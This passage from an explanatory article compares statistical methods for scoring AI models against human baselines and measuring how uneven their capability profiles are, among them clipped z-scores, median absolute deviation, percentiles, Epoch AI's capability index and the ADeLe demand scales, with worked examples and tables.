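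| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.15 times the score of the median successful player | Slightly, between levels of one game | Leading models reached 97–100% within eight months |
| AGI Score | Proficiency of a well-educated adult | Yes, up to 10 points per area | GPT-5 had full marks in two areas and 57% overall |

Three of the four caps sit at or just above ordinary human or expert performance. Such caps suit a benchmark meant to test whether AI has caught up with people, but they would flatten nearly every spike in a jaggedness profile. Morris and colleagues' ceiling of 3 is more like the Atari record cap, because it leaves room to show that a model is well above most people before further differences disappear.

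A cap also affects an average differently from a spread. An agent at the cap in every Atari game scores 100%, which correctly shows that it does not fall short of the human player, but a model at the ceiling on every task gets a misleading jaggedness index of 0.

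## Ways to compare models with humans without clipping

Clipping handles model scores far above any person's and tasks that no person can do. A method without clipping still has to handle both.

### Median absolute deviation

Morris and colleagues mention one alternative, the median absolute deviation (MAD), but do not develop it. The MAD is the median distance between the values in a set and the median of that set. In the invented arithmetic test, five people scored 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. The median is 60, the distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15, and so the MAD is 5.

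On a normal curve, half of all values lie within 0.674 SDs of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to an SD. The MAD function in TIBCO's software does this by default.

An evaluator could apply the MAD to people's scores or to the model's profile, and the two uses have very different effects. Applied to people's scores, it replaces the mean and SD in the z-score:

(x − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

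The model that scored 80 gets a MAD-based z-score of 2.7, compared with an ordinary z-score of 2. If the weakest person had given up and scored 0 instead of 45, the mean would fall to 51, the SD would rise to 26.3 and the ordinary z-score would drop to 1.1, but the MAD-based z-score would still be 2.7. This stability would help with baselines like the one for ARC-AGI-1, where some people quit early.

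Using the MAD does not limit superhuman scores. If the test had no maximum and a model scored 1,000, its MAD-based score would be 127, so the evaluator would still need a ceiling. The MAD also makes hard tasks more difficult to score, because it is zero whenever more than half of people get the same score, while the SD is zero only when everyone does. On a pass/fail task, the MAD is zero unless exactly half of people pass. A model that passes a task 40% of people can do would therefore get an infinite score.

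The second use is to replace the jaggedness index with the MAD of the raw z-scores in the profile. In the earlier two-generation example, the MAD rises from 3 for the first generation (scores of 12, 4, 1, −0.5 and −2) to 4.5 for the second (scores of 30, 10, 3.5, 1 and −1). By this measure the model appears to have become more jagged, whereas the index with a ceiling of 3 fell from 1.96 to 1.60.

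The MAD would still be 4.5 if the 30 were 3,000, or even infinite. Using it this way therefore handles both awkward cases, but only because they have almost no effect on the result. For example, a model with a z-score of 0 on six tasks, 40 on two and −10 on two has a MAD of 0. By this measure it would be perfectly smooth, although its clipped index is 1.90.

The interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, is less resistant to extremes than the MAD. Lancaster University's *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* uses the values 14, 17, 22, 27, 31, 185 and 236 as an example. The two high values raise the interquartile range to 168, while the MAD is only 10. The introduction treats this as a weakness, but for a profile of skills it is arguably a strength, because a model with two skills far above the other five is uneven.

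### Percentiles

Burnell and colleagues rank an AI system within a sample of people. Their framework covers ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The system and the people do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The evaluator combines the task scores within each faculty and reports the percentage of people the system outperforms.

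The paper describes three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover.

These are demanding standards for an individual. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half.

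Burnell and colleagues avoid using the best person in the sample as the standard because a maximum is so uncertain. The maximum also tends to rise with sample size. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 SDs above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so a system that beats everyone in the smaller sample could still fall short of the best person in the larger one. Oddly, the paper's illustration of its top profile shows a system above the sample maximum on every faculty.

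Percentiles need no clipping because they cannot exceed 100, but they barely separate high scores, even within the human range. On a normal curve, moving from a z-score of 0 to 1 adds 34 percentile points, while moving from 2 to 3 adds only 2. Magnus Carlsen and the chess engine Berserk would both be above 99.99% of rated players. The spread of a model's percentiles therefore mostly reflects how it does on tasks where it is fairly close to the average person.

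Percentiles work better than z-scores on tasks that no person can do, because they stay finite. A model that succeeds at such a task outperforms 100% of people, but if it fails, it outperforms 0%, the same as the worst possible result, even though it did as well as everyone else. Counting each tie as half fixes this by giving the model 50%.

Some AI abilities have no human equivalent to rank against. For example, AI systems take in text directly, while people must see, hear or touch it. Burnell and colleagues suggest comparing the system's comprehension of a text with that of a person reading it. They leave other abilities, such as perceiving the world through lidar (laser ranging), for later versions of the framework.

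They also suggest that item response theory could produce better scores for each faculty than simply combining results from different tasks.

### One scale for models and tests

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

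The research group Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a whole benchmark in place of each question. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability (not the ceiling), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08.

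Rearranging the formula gives the capability that a single score implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The table applies this to ARC-AGI, whose difficulty is 145.4, and ignores random error.

| Score on ARC-AGI | Implied capability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 145.4 |
| 90% | 155.9 |
| 99% | 167.3 |
| 99.9% | 178.3 |
| 100% | Infinite |

A perfect score is a problem for Epoch AI's method, just as a human SD of zero is for a z-score. The distribution it uses for random error cannot produce an exact 0 or 1, so Epoch AI also clips, limiting benchmark scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This does less harm than clipping a z-score, because other benchmarks can still show how much better one model is than another. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

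The index has no maximum. Epoch AI scores the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145.8 (90% interval 144.1 to 147.6) and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1). The gap is about half a year's progress for the leading models, which have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. But one number cannot show, as the z-scores did, that Gemini improved much more on puzzles than on mathematics.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the original version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capability, and looked for benchmarks where that number predicted scores badly. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench,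 which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These prediction errors are a form of jaggedness measured against other AI models instead of people.

The method uses no human data, so a task that no person can do is just another difficult benchmark. Difficulty is harder to estimate when no model can do the task, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it for the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

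### Adding people to the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to the data as if they were models. Its results are on the original scale, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54 and GPT-5 scores 2.81.

| Group | Estimated capability | Published scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 |
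| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 |

The last column counts the scores in the list of human baselines published by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, and some of those scores are weak evidence. One of the generalists' four scores comes from a single computer science student, and one of the experts' three is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. The "top performer" combines the best GeoBench player's score with a three-time olympiad gold medallist's result on a mathematics test, so 4.53 does not describe any one person. The lab forecast that models would reach that level by October 2027, with a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which is very narrow for a target based on two scores.

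The lab also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, because including them made average humans come out as more capable than experts. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on common-sense and visual tasks, and experts on hard science. The method estimates a task's difficulty from how often AI models fail it, so people got a lot of credit for tasks that are easy for them but hard for models. Removing those benchmarks puts the groups in a sensible order, but it also removes the tasks on which models most clearly fall short of people.

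*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains why one scale does not suit both humans and language models. Scores on different tests correlate among people because human brains are similar, and among language models because the models are similar. But what makes a test hard for one group is only loosely related to what makes it hard for the other. Lewis adds that neither pattern is the natural one, and imagines a bat scientist who credits humans with "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

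### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. Each model or human group has a score for each of four abilities, and each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The weighted sum of the scores, minus the benchmark's difficulty, goes through the same S-shaped curve as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses. The names of the four abilities come from the benchmarks that depend on them most.

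| Ability | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Below people, but leading models had not taken these tests |

This is close to a jaggedness profile with four bars and no upper limit on scores. The second result needs care because broad recall raises scores on these tests. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%, but this is not strong evidence that the model is better at doing chemistry.

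Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each model or group. At first, repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities. The lab got the runs to agree by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The first assumption is a strong one for a study of uneven abilities, because it prevents the analysis from finding anything that experts do worse than generalists.

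Even then, four of the ten runs converged to a different solution. These runs put the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities, so that models would soon pass every group. They also put leading models below average humans on fluid intelligence. The four-ability version still predicted held-out scores far better than the single scale.

Its formula also allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. That may be wrong for a task that needs several skills at once, because a model that is strong in some but weak in others would fail. The lab tried a version in which every skill was necessary, but the calculation did not converge.

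### Scales based on what a task demands

Another approach is to rate what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduces a system for this called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much a question requires each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school and level 5 is graduate study. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

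A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. The method calculates this using only questions whose highest demand, including ties, is on that scale. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that a profile depends on one model's answers. It therefore does not change when other models come out, whereas ECI scores can.

The method is less accurate for models whose abilities differ widely between subjects. Suppose a question requires level 4 mathematics and level 3 natural science, and a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in science. It will probably fail because of the science, but the failure lowers its estimated ability in mathematics.

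Level 3 on one scale need not be as hard for people as level 3 on another. Romero and colleagues try to fix this by tying each level to the share p of the world's population who would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up a scale with base B makes success B times rarer. If B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a thousand can do a level 3 task. Researchers used language models to estimate p, the share of people who would succeed, for questions from school and reasoning tests, then found the base that best fitted each scale.

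| Scale | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (amount of work) | 32 | 1,024 times |
| Attention | 17 | 289 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 times |
| Comprehension | About 1 | Hardly at all |

A two-level advance in volume would therefore be much more impressive by human standards than a two-level advance in knowledge. The comprehension result suggests that its rubric barely tracks what people find difficult. The formula would divide by zero if the base were exactly 1.

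These bases are only as accurate as the estimates of p. When the language models predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's, their accuracy varied by test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 7 points from assuming that the full sample matched the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less strongly with the real results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (about 0.83).

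In principle, the rubrics can describe a task that nobody can do, such as one requiring a million hours of work. The population formula gives such a task no finite level, because L is infinite when p is zero. With a base of 10, the formula's highest finite level is about 9.9, for a task that only one living person could do. In practice, the first version of ADeLe has no questions above level 5, and the best models have already passed that level on every scale, so their scores are extrapolations.

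The next table compares four of the methods on a pass/fail task that a model passes. The last column gives the level of the task.

| Share of people who pass | Clipped z-score, C = 3 | MAD version of z | Percentile, counting half of ties | Level, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.82 | Undefined | 70 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 1.22 | Infinite | 80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 3 | Infinite | 95 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 3 | Infinite | 99.95 | 3 |
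| Nobody | 3 | Infinite | 100 | Infinite |

Only the percentile has a finite, distinct value in every row, though the last three values are just 5 points apart. The population levels separate rare skills best, as long as someone has the skill.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

All of these methods except the percentile are meant to show how much better one result is than another. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability can do this. A rise of one degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but test scores usually don't have equal intervals like this. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than someone who gets 4, but it makes no sense to call them 50% better.

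Epoch AI's *FAQ*, by contrast, describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose. Other curves can fit the scores as well and would space the models differently.

Examiners can make stronger assumptions, such as giving every question the same slope. Steps on the scale then have a definite meaning, but they measure changes in the odds of answering those questions correctly, which is not quite the same as skill. Examiners can instead drop the assumption about the curve's shape, but then they can only rank the models.

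Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice, since replacing ECI values with ranks gives similar results. A bigger worry is that the tests have changed along with the models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many concentrate on the mathematics and coding that newer models are trained to do. The apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 could partly be due to these changes in the tests.

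The size of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 depends heavily on the scale. On the ECI they are 5 points apart, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. On the time horizon, they are at 293 and 719 minutes. This scale measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If equal numbers of minutes were equal gains in capability, that 426-minute rise would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

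The objection applies to z-scores too. Their unit, the human SD, is clear once the test and the people are fixed, but the distance between two scores may not reflect the distance between the abilities they measure. The jaggedness index has the same problem because it is calculated from distances between scores.

On a hypothetical task, people solve a median of 10 problems an hour, and the base-10 logarithms of their speeds are normally distributed with an SD of 0.25. The speeds themselves have a mean of 11.8 and an SD of 7.4. An evaluator could reasonably use either the speeds or their logarithms. Two models both match the human mean on a second task, and the choice of scale for the first task doesn't affect that.

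| Model | Problems an hour | z from speeds | z from logarithms | Index from speeds | Index from logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1.78 | 1.59 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | −1.19 | −2.09 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

Model A is more jagged than model B if the evaluator uses speeds, but less jagged if the evaluator uses the logarithms of the same speeds. A ceiling of 3 changes none of these scores.

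Clipping does help for scores far from the human average. A model that solved 1,000 problems an hour would have a raw z-score of 134 using speeds and 8 using their logarithms, but clipping would reduce both to 3.
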